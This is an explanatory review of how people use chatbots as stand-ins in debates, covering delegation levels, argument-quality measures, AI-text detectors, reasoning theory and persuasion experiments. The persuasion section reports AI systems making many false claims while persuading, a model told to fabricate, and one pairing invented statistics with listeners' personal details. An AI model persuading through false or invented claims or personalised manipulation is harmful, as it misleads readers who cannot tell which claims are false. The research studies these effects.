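# AI Chatbots as Stand-ins in Human Debates and Their Effects on the Quality of Argument

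## What it means to argue through a chatbot

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on huge collections of text to produce more text. People use them to handle disagreements. A chatbot can write someone's case, answer an opponent, haggle over a price or draft a complaint to the council. An AI system that does this for someone in a dispute is a proxy, and giving it some or all of the work is delegation. Researchers in political science, linguistics and computer science have begun to study how delegation changes the arguments, the people who delegate and the people who have to reply.

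An ordinary case comes from a technology forum thread titled *Apple just proved AI "reasoning" models ... don't actually reason at all*. One user had argued that AI lets people who have a good idea for a comic but can't draw get it made. Another replied that someone who doesn't understand how art works would end up with a boring comic whatever the idea. The first user pasted that reply into ChatGPT, asked it to identify the logical fallacies, and posted its answer, which listed five fallacies, each with a quotation, followed by a summary table and an offer to help rewrite the comment.

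Some of the five accusations could be defended. For example, telling people who can't draw to write an essay instead does ignore the option of learning to draw. But another accused the opponent of calling the webcomics SMBC and xkcd bad. The opponent had written that popular webcomics were very simple visually *or* bad, and ChatGPT's quotation began after the "or". The opponent pointed out the misreading, told the poster "you actually just delegated your thinking to it", and declined to go through the rest. A bystander complained that the post had wasted everyone's time. The poster conceded that the chatbot had lacked context and that a human still needs to review its output, but maintained that it had found real fallacies.

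### From light editing to agents

People hand over very different amounts of the work. In rising order:

1. Light editing. The person has the reasons and the words, and the chatbot fixes the grammar or smooths the prose.
2. Research. The chatbot supplies facts, figures or precedents, and the person decides what they prove.
3. Drafting. The person picks a side and perhaps a few points. The chatbot writes the text and usually ends up choosing most of the reasons.
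4. Rebuttal on demand. The person pastes in what the opponent wrote and asks for an answer, as in the quarrel about comics. Nothing in this procedure requires the person to have understood the opponent.
5. Summoning a bot into a public thread, as users of X do when they tag its chatbot Grok. The bot replies under its own name, and the person who called it sees the text no earlier than anyone else.
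6. An agent that argues alone. An agent is an LLM-based system that can take actions such as posting or bargaining. The person sets the aim and may never read the exchange.

In practice, people combine these forms. In *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed football fans using ChatGPT for research, drafting and rebuttal in the same set of debates. Such use can also escalate without anyone deciding that it should. In *Arguing with an LLM*, a thread on the forum of the Godot game engine, a programmer describes a client who ran his plans through an LLM, asked the programmer to criticise them, fed the criticism back to the LLM and pasted its answers into the chat for a whole day. The programmer did not know at first that his criticism was going to an LLM. One commenter described the client as playing "a proxy to the LLM", a reversal of the usual relation, with the human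 carrying messages for the machine.

How much work a writer delegates to a chatbot is also a separate question from who takes responsibility for the result. On the forum of the Swift programming language, in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a contributor expected the project's policy to allow LLM help with posts as long as people take personal responsibility for them. He worried about the constant temptation to say convincing things one can't back up, which he said most writers resist because it feels like lying. A writer who passes on a chatbot's unsupported claim never has that feeling, because they don't know the claim is unsupported. Philosophers use the word testimony for a statement that a speaker vouches for and can be asked to defend, which hardly describes a pasted answer that nobody has checked.

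Disclosing that the text came from a chatbot doesn't settle this. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the user embedding-shape raised the case of people who do disclose it, in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*. Several commenters compared such replies to pasting the first search result without comment. One asked about a harder case, in which someone offers their own explanation and mentions that a chatbot's answer supports it.

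### Proxies and mediators

A proxy works for one party, while a mediator works for everyone in the discussion and can succeed no matter who prevails. Much of the research on AI in public debate concerns mediators. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 tasks that software could take on in online political discussion, such as translating between participants or flagging comments that need a human moderator's attention. It also describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which an assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM, suggested rewordings to people as they discussed gun control one on one. The conversations improved, and people felt better understood.

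That assistant did something that looks just like light editing, but it was a mediator because its purpose was to improve the conversation for both people. The same model with the instruction "make this harder to answer" would have been a proxy. Other mediators do none of the writing. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the AI prompts participants to reflect on their views, and they do their own arguing. A bot summoned into a thread is harder to classify. It looks like a referee but is probably closer to a witness called by one side, because one party chose the question and when to ask it.

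### Measuring the quality of an argument

Whether delegation makes arguments better depends on what counts as better. The most widely adopted scheme, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and drew out three dimensions:

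- Cogency: the premises are worth believing, bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to draw it.
- Effectiveness: the text persuades its audience, or strengthens agreement that already exists. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style and good order all contribute.
- Reasonableness: the text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and it rebuts the objections one could anticipate.

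Their own example is a short argument against the death penalty that leaves its conclusion unstated. Its premises are that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and that executing a person violates that right.

The argument is fairly cogent. Its conclusion more or less follows from its premises, although a supporter of the death penalty will object to "inalienable", since states already take away murderers' liberty. In terms of effectiveness, it is clear and well ordered but does little to build the author's credibility, and as Wachsmuth and colleagues note, a reader upset by a particular murder may reject the first premise outright. It is weakest on reasonableness because it does not address deterrence or the view that some crimes deserve death.

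Most human arguments also handle counterarguments poorly. Three annotators scored 320 texts from debate websites on a scale from 1 to 3. Of the 304 texts that all three accepted as arguments, 231 got the lowest mark for answering counterarguments and only one got the highest. A chatbot that adds a paragraph on objections by default would outscore nearly all of them on this measure.

The scores are rough. All three annotators agreed on between 17% and 45% of texts, depending on the dimension. Even the pair who agreed most reached only 0.26 to 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' scores for cogency and effectiveness also correlated at 0.81. This may be because good reasoning persuades people or because people credit whatever persuades them with good reasoning, and we can't determine which from ratings of this kind. That is a reason to reserve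 "argument quality" for cogency and reasonableness, and to measure persuasive effect separately, as the change in an audience's stated agreement compared with a control group.

Researchers now often use LLMs to judge arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has them compare arguments in pairs on the same three dimensions. Small changes in the wording of the instructions matter. Wachsmuth and colleagues had required good reasons to rebut counterarguments, but *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) includes a set of simplified definitions in which good reasons "consider" any that may arise. An argument can meet this simpler standard by mentioning an objection without answering it.

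Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons before reaching a judgement. The standard measure of it, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), is older. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) built the index in *Measuring Political Deliberation* on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences. Coders take one speech at a time, identify its demand and assign codes in seven categories. The table shows these codes for the death-penalty argument, treated as the opening speech in a debate on abolition. The last column gives the codes for an imaginary chatbot revision of the speech. The revision adds that courts make mistakes no one can undo after an execution, calls deterrence a serious concern and offers life imprisonment as a compromise.

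| Category | Codes | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 interrupted; 1 normal | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason; 1 reason without a link to the demand; 2 one complete inference; 3 two or more | 2 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 group interests; 1 neutral; 2 common good | 1 | 1 |
| Respect toward groups | 0 only negative; 1 implicit; 2 explicit | 1 | 1 |
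| Respect toward demands | 0 only negative; 1 implicit; 2 explicit | not coded | not coded |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0 ignored; 1 degraded; 2 neutral; 3 valued | not coded | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds position; 1 proposal for another agenda; 2 mediating proposal | 0 | 2 |

(A strict coder might count murderers as a group with interests and give 0 for content. Respect toward demands drops out because the speaker supports the only demand on the table.)

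The revision scores much higher, even though the speaker may not believe any of it. Habermas's theory also requires authenticity, the absence of deception about one's intentions, but Steenbergen and colleagues left it out of the index because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants. That omission was tolerable for members of parliament. When a chatbot writes for someone, however, the main question is whether the person who posted the compromise accepts it, or even knows it is there. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a related objection to using the index on LLMs, which is that the scores record how agents talk and not whether they reason together.

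Coders apply the DQI consistently. Two of them agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements about a 1998 House of Commons debate, although both had helped invent the index. Agreement was lowest, at 73%, on the level of justification, the category closest to cogency. Newer work automates the coding. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) has LLMs write the codebooks, and treats agreement between several models as evidence that the criteria are not peculiar to one model. This is reasonable evidence, but models trained on similar text can share a bias toward the same kind of prose, which matters a good deal when a model also wrote the prose being judged.

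### The argument, the exchange and the pool

A chatbot can change the quality of argument at three levels: the single argument, the exchange between the parties, and the pool of arguments available to everyone. Wachsmuth and colleagues' scheme works best on single texts, while the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is used to rate speeches over the course of a debate. Neither covers the pool, and assessing it requires measures of variety across many people's texts.

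The levels can move in opposite directions. As a piece of writing, the list of fallacies in the quarrel about comics was tidier than most forum comments, and politer. It also brought discussion of its own contents almost to a stop, because the opponent saw no point in answering somebody who might not have read it. The Godot client's LLM had a different effect on the exchange. He had asked it to be critical, so when the real problems ran out it went on producing others, including problems with features nobody had proposed. Many of these would have been sensible points about some other project, and the programmer had to explain each time why they didn't apply to this one. (He also saw a benefit, since he got to review the design before the client wrote any code.)

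A message can also help an exchange even if it is a poor argument. Asking "Did you mean that SMBC is bad, or just simply drawn?" would have cleared up the misreading in one line, but the question doesn't argue for anything, and the DQI doesn't code clarifying questions because they contain no demand.

To see how chatbots can affect the pool of arguments, imagine forty residents objecting to a new road. Without a chatbot, they write forty clumsy letters that give twenty-five different reasons between them, including one from a woman who knows that the culvert floods. If they all ask a chatbot for a letter, each may get the same four well-made paragraphs on traffic, noise, air and safety. Each letter would be better than the one it replaced, but the planning officer would lose twenty-one reasons, including the flooding culvert. If the woman writes badly and would not have sent anything without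 help, however, the chatbot has added to the pool, provided she told it about the culvert. The exchange may still suffer if the officer phones her and she can't explain the rest of her letter.

### How AI-text detectors work

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know who used a chatbot, so many of them rely on an AI-text detector, software that estimates how likely it is that an LLM wrote a text. The simplest method, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses as a baseline, measures how predictable the text is. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the detector averages the logarithms:

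score = (1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)

LLMs tend to choose likely words, so a high average word probability suggests that AI wrote the text. Conventional human prose is also predictable, which is one source of error. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram instead use neural networks trained on many human and AI texts. Pangram's training pairs human samples with closely matching AI texts, which encourages the network to learn differences in style rather than topic.

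These detectors do very well on clear-cut material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake, though a sample of 200 human texts can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Vendors advertise similar figures; *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records a claim of 99.98% accuracy for Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first. It found that Originality.ai was good at catching AI text but also flagged more human writing.

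Text that is partly human is much harder for detectors to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so every alarm was false. The label "AI" produced few false alarms, but counting GPTZero's "mixed" label and low-confidence verdicts as well increased them about tenfold. Detectors also disagree with one another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 of which Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 articles human, and 40% of the whole sample AI.

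Small error rates matter more when AI text is rare. If 200 of 10,000 forum comments are AI-written, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 190 AI comments and 98 human ones. About a third of the "AI" group that a researcher analyses would then be written by people. Random errors make the AI and human groups look more alike than they are, but the errors may well not be random. A detector that mostly catches unedited pasting will fill the AI group with comments from careless users, and researchers could then blame the chatbot for the users' carelessness.

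Detectors also respond to wording, so they can be wrong about how much of the reasoning a person delegated. Someone who retypes a chatbot's rebuttal in their own words has delegated nearly all of the thinking but will probably pass as human. If a person works out the whole argument and uses a chatbot only to fix the grammar, the text may be labeled "mixed", and a study with a loose threshold will count that person as an AI user.

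## What theories of group reasoning predict

Whether passing on a chatbot's rebuttal does harm depends on what reasoning is for, even if an argument is equally good whoever came up with it. If people reason mainly to work out the truth for themselves, handing the job to a more capable system should leave them with better beliefs. But if reasoning is mainly something people do to one another, the effect depends heavily on which part of the job they hand over.

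### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, defend the social view. People depend on what others tell them, but others sometimes mislead, so listeners judge how far to trust the speaker and whether the claim fits with what they already believe. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance. When a listener won't take an honest speaker's word, the speaker can start from premises the listener accepts and show that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. On this theory, reasoning evolved mainly to produce and judge such arguments.

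In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may well ignore him. But she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, even though she trusts him no more than before.

If that is what reasoning is for, people should reason differently when they make arguments than when they evaluate them. A speaker wants to convince, so they look for reasons that support their own view, which is confirmation bias. They also don't look very hard, because almost any argument is open to dozens of objections, and it takes less effort to wait and see which ones come up than to prepare for them all. A listener doesn't want to fall for a bad argument, but gains from accepting a good one even if it is unwelcome. Mercier describes people as "biased and lazy" when they produce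 arguments and "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's.

One experiment tested this by tricking participants. They gave reasons for their answers to logic problems, then judged reasons presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. However, about half of the participants did notice, according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, and the researchers excluded them from the result. They tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly describe people who weren't paying attention.

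The theory also explains why groups can do better than their members. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People tend to pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people working alone get this right, but Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which groups reached 80%. Some of the gain comes from one member seeing the answer and convincing the rest. But if one person in ten can solve the problem, a group of five will include such a person about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so many of the groups must have pieced the answer together from attempts that were each partly wrong.

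The evidence is weaker for the kind of dispute people take to chatbots, since most political questions, unlike card puzzles, have no provable answer. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, concede that studies of political discussion can't separate the effect of arguments from the effect of information people pick up during the discussion.

The claim that people evaluate arguments fairly is also less certain than it sounds. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of deterrence with almost identical methods, and each side thought the study that contradicted its view was much worse. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were producing counterarguments, not evaluating. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any unfair evaluation can be reclassified as producing arguments. Mercier lists the effect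 of prior beliefs on evaluation as an open question.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people have since used it for reflection and important decisions. If Evans is right, people who delegate their arguments to chatbots could also lose practice at making up their own minds.

### What delegation should change

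If a person lets a chatbot write their case but still reads and weighs the replies, the case should answer more objections from the start, because anticipating them takes a chatbot much less effort than it takes a human. The chatbot will be one-sided if its user tells it which side to take, but so are human speakers, and under the theory this is harmless as long as someone on the other side is checking the case.

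Problems are more likely to arise before the user posts anything. People are most demanding about arguments they disagree with, and the chatbot's draft supports a conclusion the user already holds. The user is therefore likely to accept weak reasons that they would have caught in an opponent's post. The group may also lose information that only the user has. Mercier and Sperber think one-sided searching works well in groups partly because each member is often best placed to find the arguments for their own favourite solution, like the woman in the road example who knows that the culvert floods.

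de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, try to avoid both problems by fixing the order of work. People first come up with their own arguments without a chatbot. They then use one to put those arguments more clearly, and finally to attack them, as a rehearsal for the discussion with other people. This is a sensible application of the theory, but de Jong and colleagues offer it as a proposal and haven't tested it.

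Delegating evaluation should do more damage, because evaluation is the part that catches errors. The user who asked ChatGPT to list the fallacies in a comment about comics never had to consider whether the comment was right. Mercier and Landemore would say he wasn't deliberating. On their definition, a listener who uses an argument only to come up with counterarguments hasn't evaluated it, because the argument had no chance of changing their mind.

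A chatbot might still be the fairer judge, particularly for someone as committed as the people in the death penalty experiment. That depends on how well chatbots evaluate reasoning, and their strengths and weaknesses seem to be the opposite of humans'. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) spoiled the reasoning in maths solutions but kept the right answers, for instance by deleting a step or making the argument circular. All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. When they graded the spoiled solutions, GPT 5 caught only 51.6% of them, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, caught 83.4%. Working on easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% and caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions.

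The models often worked out the answer independently, found that it matched, and then overlooked or excused the bad steps. In four open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal signal of a right answer with that of a wrong one, and this alone reversed more than half of the mistaken verdicts. The equivalent in a dispute would be a chatbot that judges bad arguments too leniently when it would have reached the same conclusion anyway. Maths problems alone can't establish that this happens, and the newer models in the study were much better graders than the older ones. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a system that writes excellent arguments is equally good at judging them.

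Mercier and Landemore describe two actors who learn and perform a transcript of two other people deliberating. The actors say the same words, but they are remembering them, not deliberating. Two people who delegate their whole debate by pasting each other's messages into chatbots are in much the same position. The models may be doing real reasoning, and a bystander could learn a lot from the transcript, but the two people who disagree have no occasion to change their minds.

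### Mill and the hired advocate

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it mattered who makes an argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that someone who knows only their own side of a question doesn't really know even that, because they can't tell whether their reasons would withstand objections. They have to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and defend them in earnest, as well as they can, not just from their own teachers, who also supply the refutations. Otherwise they never feel the full force of the difficulty their own view has to overcome.

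Some experimental evidence supports this. Mercier and Sperber describe a version of the card task in which the rule was a stereotype about a group. Participants who belonged to the group, and for whom the stereotype was unflattering, found the right way to test it more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for everyone else. People with a reason to want the rule to be false were better at looking for evidence against it.

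People can have a motive to look hard for arguments without believing the conclusion, as a lawyer with a fee at stake may. Mill praises Cicero for studying his opponents' cases at least as closely as his own, and says that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A chatbot is a convenient devil's advocate for anyone who asks it to attack their own view. But people who use chatbots as stand-ins in debates mostly ask for arguments for what they already think, which someone else then has to answer.

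Law courts are the obvious counterexample to Mill, since they rely on advocates who may not believe their own case. In England, a barrister must generally take any suitable case offered, whatever they think of the client. But in court the facts come from witnesses, who swear to them and face cross-examination, while the advocate only argues about what the facts show. A chatbot's post usually combines factual claims with argument, which matters for the argument from testimony.

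Speechwriting is closer to what chatbots do. A politician reads out someone else's words, and this seems acceptable because the politician publicly adopts them and must then answer questions without the writer's help. Speechwriting works less well when a party sends the same talking points to all its candidates, because voters who question ten of them get the same answer from each.

Competitive debaters often argue brilliantly for sides assigned by lot, so a speaker can make a strong case without believing it. But unlike a person pasting a chatbot's text, debaters have to come up with replies on the spot. Debating is also weak evidence about whether assigned speakers help anyone find the truth, because the judges reward performance. Mercier and Landemore likewise argue that speakers in formal debates care more about seeming articulate than about reaching a good solution.

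Hired advocacy, then, can serve the truth, but only under conditions that courts go to some trouble to create:

- Equal access. Both sides need advocates of similar skill, or the judge will mistake the better advocate for the better case. Cheap chatbots could improve on the legal system here, at least until the best ones cost much more than the rest.
- An attentive judge. Somebody with no stake in the result has to hear both sides out. Mill thought that the clash of opinions did more good to calm bystanders than to the partisans, and a public thread may have plenty of bystanders. Few of them will read two thousand words from each side, and chatbots make it easy to write two thousand words.
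- Penalties for falsehood. Witnesses risk prosecution for perjury, and lawyers who mislead a court can lose their licence. The chatbot has no licence to lose, and its user can say that the chatbot got it wrong.

Mercier adds that the participants in any discussion need some incentive in common, even if it is only that everyone is better off with accurate beliefs. Two strangers trying to humiliate each other online may lack one, unlike two neighbours who have to agree on a fence.

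### Diversity and the cost of sharing a chatbot

Another line of theory concerns the mix of people in a group. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a problem as a landscape whose summit is the best solution. Each problem solver is a rule that moves from any point to one at least as high, then stops. Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Every solver gets stuck somewhere below the summit, but some other solver can always climb further from there. A large enough random group will include every kind of solver and always reach the summit. An equally large group of top performers may be many copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places. In a simulation with 2,000 points and 6,840 possible solvers, ten random solvers also beat the ten best.

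The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used this result to defend democracy. She argues that nobody knows in advance which perspectives a political problem will require, so it is safer to include many people than to pick a few clever ones.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, shows that the theorem used to argue that diverse groups can outperform more able ones is false as first stated and, once corrected, does little more than repeat its assumptions. It assumes that no solver always succeeds alone and that all of them together always do, so the full set must beat copies of one. When Thompson re-ran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than the median random group, which suggests that the benefit came from randomness. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also repeated the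 work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't show when.

Experiments support the idea better than the theorem does. Mercier and Landemore cite one in which groups of three estimated the leading causes of death in the United States. Nearly a third of the groups were more accurate than their best member, and the groups whose members had disagreed most beforehand did best.

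Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem needs exact copies of a problem solver, who add nothing to what the original contributes. As Thompson says, this is absurd as a description of job applicants, but it fits people who all paste the same chatbot's answer reasonably well.

The harm from such copying doesn't depend on Hong and Page's result. Suppose ten people are discussing a plan, and each has an independent 20% chance of raising a decisive argument against it. Suppose a chatbot's output also has a 20% chance of including that argument. The chance that the argument is raised at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of separate attempts to think of it. If several people post the same chatbot output, they make only one attempt between them, which lowers n.

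| Who thinks separately | Separate attempts | Chance that the argument comes up |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people | 10 | 89% |
| Five people, while five share one output | 6 | 74% |
| Nobody; all ten share one output | 1 | 20% |

In all three cases, an average of two people out of ten raise the argument, so a researcher who graded the contributions one at a time would find no difference between the groups. But when everyone shares, either all ten people make the argument or none does.

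A better chatbot reduces the loss. If five of the ten people share a chatbot, the group is at least as likely to hear the argument as ten separate thinkers when the chatbot includes it at least 67% of the time. If all ten share, the chatbot must include it at least 89% of the time. That may be easy for a well-known objection, but the chatbot has almost no chance of raising the flooding culvert unless somebody mentions it. The example also exaggerates the difference, because people who read the same newspapers don't think independently, and chatbots give different answers to different prompts. Researchers need to study real texts to measure how alike their arguments are in practice.

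Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, would call this a portfolio effect, a gain from having more chances to succeed. He thinks diversity helps problem solving mainly because people combine their methods. If he is right, the table leaves out part of what a group loses by sharing. The table also assumes that the other nine will recognise a decisive argument when they hear one, which is less likely if they have also delegated the listening to chatbots.

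### Testable predictions

1. Arguments written with a chatbot will answer more objections than unaided ones. The gap will shrink when the unaided writers face a live opponent, because people improve their arguments under challenge.
2. People will miss more errors in a chatbot's draft when it supports their view than when it opposes it.
3. People who let a chatbot answer their opponents will change their minds less often than people who read and answer the same arguments themselves.
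4. On problems with a checkable answer, groups that delegate only the writing will do better than groups that also delegate the judging. This difference should shrink or reverse as models become better judges.
5. Groups whose members write down their own reasons before opening a chatbot will produce a wider range of arguments than groups that start with the chatbot.
6. When many people use the same chatbot, their texts will contain fewer distinct arguments in total, even if each text is better. Local and personal knowledge will suffer most.
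7. People who hold an unpopular view will raise good arguments for it that assigned speakers and chatbots miss, and will defend them better under questioning.
8. Chatbot advocates will help an audience reach accurate judgements when both sides have them, the audience has to read both sides, and false claims carry a penalty. Removing any of these conditions will make the judgements less accurate.

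## Persuasion experiments: whether AI arguments win, and why

Most of these predictions are about how well a group reasons, but persuasion experiments measure only how persuasive an argument is. Researchers usually have people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after they read or discuss the argument, and report the effect in percentage points (pp).

Until recently, it wasn't clear that AI was any more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence of an overall difference. For *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), Havin and Kleinman had Hebrew speakers discuss five policy questions on the messaging app Telegram. People who talked to GPT-4 changed 19.2% of their answers, and those who talked to another person changed 23.6%, which isn't a significant difference.

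### AI against champion debaters

Newer models do much better, even against experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments that tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to rely on information.

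The control group also chatted with an AI system, but about a neutral topic. Because of this active control, the effects can't come merely from spending 15 minutes chatting or from answering the same question twice.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
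| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 pp.)

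The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

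Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### The volume of information

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI in two ways, first by coaching the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

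The researchers then held the AI to human length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. Before this, its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to write. Under the limits, the AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and reported learning less, and these ratings fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

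An AI that has to write like a human seems to argue about as well as a coached champion, and the rest of its lead comes from being able to write more than five times as much almost instantly. The number of claims a persuader makes also predicts success among humans. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The claim count may not be the whole explanation. The constraint limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The constrained AI also did no better than the coached debaters, despite making more than twice as many claims. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation. They must have persuaded more with each claim or made up the difference in some other way.

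It also isn't clear why more claims persuade. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Winning by giving listeners the argument that matters to them would be more respectable than winning by impressing them with a long list, which would not be respectable at all. These explanations can't be distinguished using Hackenburg and colleagues' data.

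The main rival explanation is tone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also found that AI beat paid human persuaders, and suggested that it won by expressing more conviction. But in the 2026 experiments AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce AI's lead. Volume may also help explain the tie in the earlier Hebrew experiment, because Havin and Kleinman had a second model shorten each of GPT-4's messages and rewrite it in the user's own style.

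### The cost in accuracy

An AI system that makes more claims also gets more of them wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments by much the same group, in which 76,977 people talked to 19 models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction.

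The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy. For a version of GPT-4o released in March 2025, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions and 62% under this one. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were false. An average conversation had about one false claim.

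When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims aren't what persuades people. The errors look like a by-product of having to produce so many facts. However, in *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) found that an AI combining invented statistics with personal details about the listener moved people 51% of the time, compared with 32% for passages written by humans. But the study had only 33 participants, and it compared a whole debate with the AI to a single human-written passage.

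Listeners are not a reliable check on false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Someone who asks a chatbot to make their post more convincing is therefore likely to get a longer list of claims, more of which they can't back up, and their readers probably won't be able to tell which ones those are.

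### Whether true claims keep an advantage

Liu and colleagues tested true and false claims separately. People took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. For each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

| Persuader | Quiz takers who chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Quiz takers who chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
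|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

True claims won far more often, whether Claude or a human argued for them. But Claude's lead over the humans was about three times as large for false claims as for true ones, perhaps partly because the humans were already close to the maximum when arguing for true answers. The advantage of true claims is also smaller than it looks, because the table counts people who already knew the right answer as persuaded.

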